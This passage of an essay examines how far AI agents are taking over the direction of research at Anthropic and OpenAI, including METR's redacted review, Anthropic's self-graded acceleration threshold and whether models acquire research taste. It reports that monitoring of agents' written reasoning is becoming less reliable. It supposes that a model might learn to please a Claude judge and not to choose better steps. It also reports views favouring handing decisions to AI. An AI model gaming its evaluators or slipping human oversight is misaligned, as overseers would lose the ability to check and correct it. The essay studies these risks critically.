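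Most of this evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, where agents are strongest. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledges in *An Alien Mind* that current training generally improves easily measured abilities faster than those that are hard to quantify. A company could therefore double its pace by these measures while moving much more slowly on problems that nobody can score.

### How far outsiders can check

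Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from METR's report, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to keep confidential information from helping other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose the redactions, so readers know how much is missing but must trust METR's judgement.

Anthropic also makes the first judgment of whether its progress has crossed the threshold in its safety policy for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Progress crosses the threshold if it reaches twice the fastest pace sustained before AI contributed much and AI is a plausible cause. The company wrote the threshold and measures the progress itself. In its public risk report of August 2026, it wrote that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly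 Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two, and the company considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models was low, but thought they had plausibly crossed the early warning threshold. Anthropic has since told investors, in a filing for its planned share sale, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra thinks it already has. The disagreement is partly about a few hundredths on an uncertain scale. Anthropic may have reported its best guess honestly, but it had more to lose than METR from saying the threshold had been crossed.

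An outsider can't learn from any of these checks who chose the research. METR measured how fast the models were improving, which is little evidence of whether an employee or an agent first proposed the work that improved them. Both companies also have reasons to present the division of labour as they do, since fast agents appeal to customers and investors, and an assurance that people remain in charge appeals to regulators. The assurance may still be true, but an independent audit of who proposed the projects would be stronger evidence.

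### Is research taste one more skill?

Anthropic calls research taste, the judgement that distinguishes a great researcher from a competent one, a human advantage "for now". In one of the two futures it considers, more computing power and data may not produce that judgement, and people would keep choosing research directions until somebody found a new kind of model. Anthropic thinks AI would still speed up research, because most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Ideas as important as the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, arrive years apart.

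On the other account, taste is an ability that models lack at first and later acquire. Anthropic compares it to explaining why a joke is funny, which models once did badly and now do well. The rise from 51 to 64 percent in the next-step test is some evidence for this, as is the experience of Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding agent. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Mowshowitz quotes him as saying that Fable 5 has judgement and taste that earlier models lacked, and that he trusts it more as a result. But Cherny was describing work on a product he knows well, where he could quickly see if a suggestion was bad.

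Later tests by Anthropic show that the weakness persisted. Anthropic wrote in the September 2026 system card (a published report on a model's tests) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 that the model remained "well below the capability of our human researchers and engineers". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the November card for Mythos 5.2, which reported "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment" in biology exercises. The model cited papers that were only superficially relevant and overestimated the novelty of a small variation on existing work. Epoch AI found similar faults in November when it ran its own research tasks on Fable 5.2, which is the same underlying model. Mowshowitz expects somebody to find a way around such failures eventually, but doubts that tests of this kind would reveal it in advance.

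The comparison with jokes leaves out how a model gets its feedback. A reader can tell at once whether an explanation of a joke is right, but the value of a research direction may not be clear for years. Human researchers develop taste despite the same delay. The companies also have records of thousands of sessions and how each one ended, which no single researcher has. Anthropic's next-step test could become training data with little extra work. A model trained on it might learn to choose better steps, or it might learn to write suggestions that a Claude judge prefers, and the test score would rise in both cases.

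Much of the dispute comes from using the word "taste" for both predicting which approach will work and deciding which results are worth having. A laboratory can check predictions against results, so models will probably keep getting better at them and may overtake people. Pachocki gives an example of the second ability when he writes that OpenAI could make its models better at mathematical research if it tried, but puts automated AI research and alignment first because it considers them more urgent. No experiment could show that this was the right priority. A model might argue well for a different one, but its skill at prediction would not give it the authority to decide. Whether people have a lasting role in these decisions depends on whether they choose to keep it.

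### Steering ten times as much work

In the arithmetic above, a researcher who takes on ten projects still gives each of them five hours of direction, but she loses some control because she no longer does the other 95 hours of work herself. She used to learn from that work which measurements were unreliable and which failures were interesting. Now she depends on the agents' reports for that knowledge, much as the investigator at one of HLER's gates depends on a proposal. One Anthropic employee said that on days when everything breaks, "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore."

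She may also hear fewer objections. At OpenAI, fewer researchers now come to the sessions where colleagues help them with broken experiments, and one team has stopped holding them. Another Anthropic employee regretted that each small favour Claude takes over is "a lost bid for human collaboration". A colleague helping to fix a script has more reason than an agent told to fix it to ask what the script is for, and that question sometimes changes the project.

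Agents that extend a researcher's reach can still give her more control, if she uses them to compare directions. With agents that can try an idea in a day, she could run three versions of a question and drop two, where she once had to commit to one for months. But if she uses the time they save to take on ten times as many projects, she will have broader influence and know less about each one.

Both companies acknowledge that they have not solved this. Pachocki writes that the core challenge is to automate AI research "in a way that keeps people a part of" it. He also reports that reading agents' written reasoning, one of OpenAI's main ways of monitoring them, is becoming less reliable. Anthropic's Jack Clark told Axios, in *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors*, that organisations need tools to verify that AI systems' work is correct and matches human intentions. Pachocki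 hopes that laboratories will slow down voluntarily until they share safety standards, but he also says the strongest argument for continuing to train smarter models quickly is the need to defend against other AI. Kahn points out that this argument is circular, since each advance becomes a reason for the next.

By November 2026 the argument had widened from research to government. Axios reported that month that some Anthropic employees expect humanity to hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and think that in many cases it should. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, both argued for keeping humans in charge. Newsweek reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it "absurd" to suggest that he favours surrendering human free will. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #197* that Amodei has since published an essay on what AI legislation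 should include.

Amodei distinguished AI that governs society from AI that completes a task, such as driving a car. Choosing what an AI company should research next has something in common with both. Inside the company it looks like a task that an agent good at predicting results might do well. But if the research leads to a much more powerful model, the choice affects many people who had no say in it, whether an employee or an agent made it.
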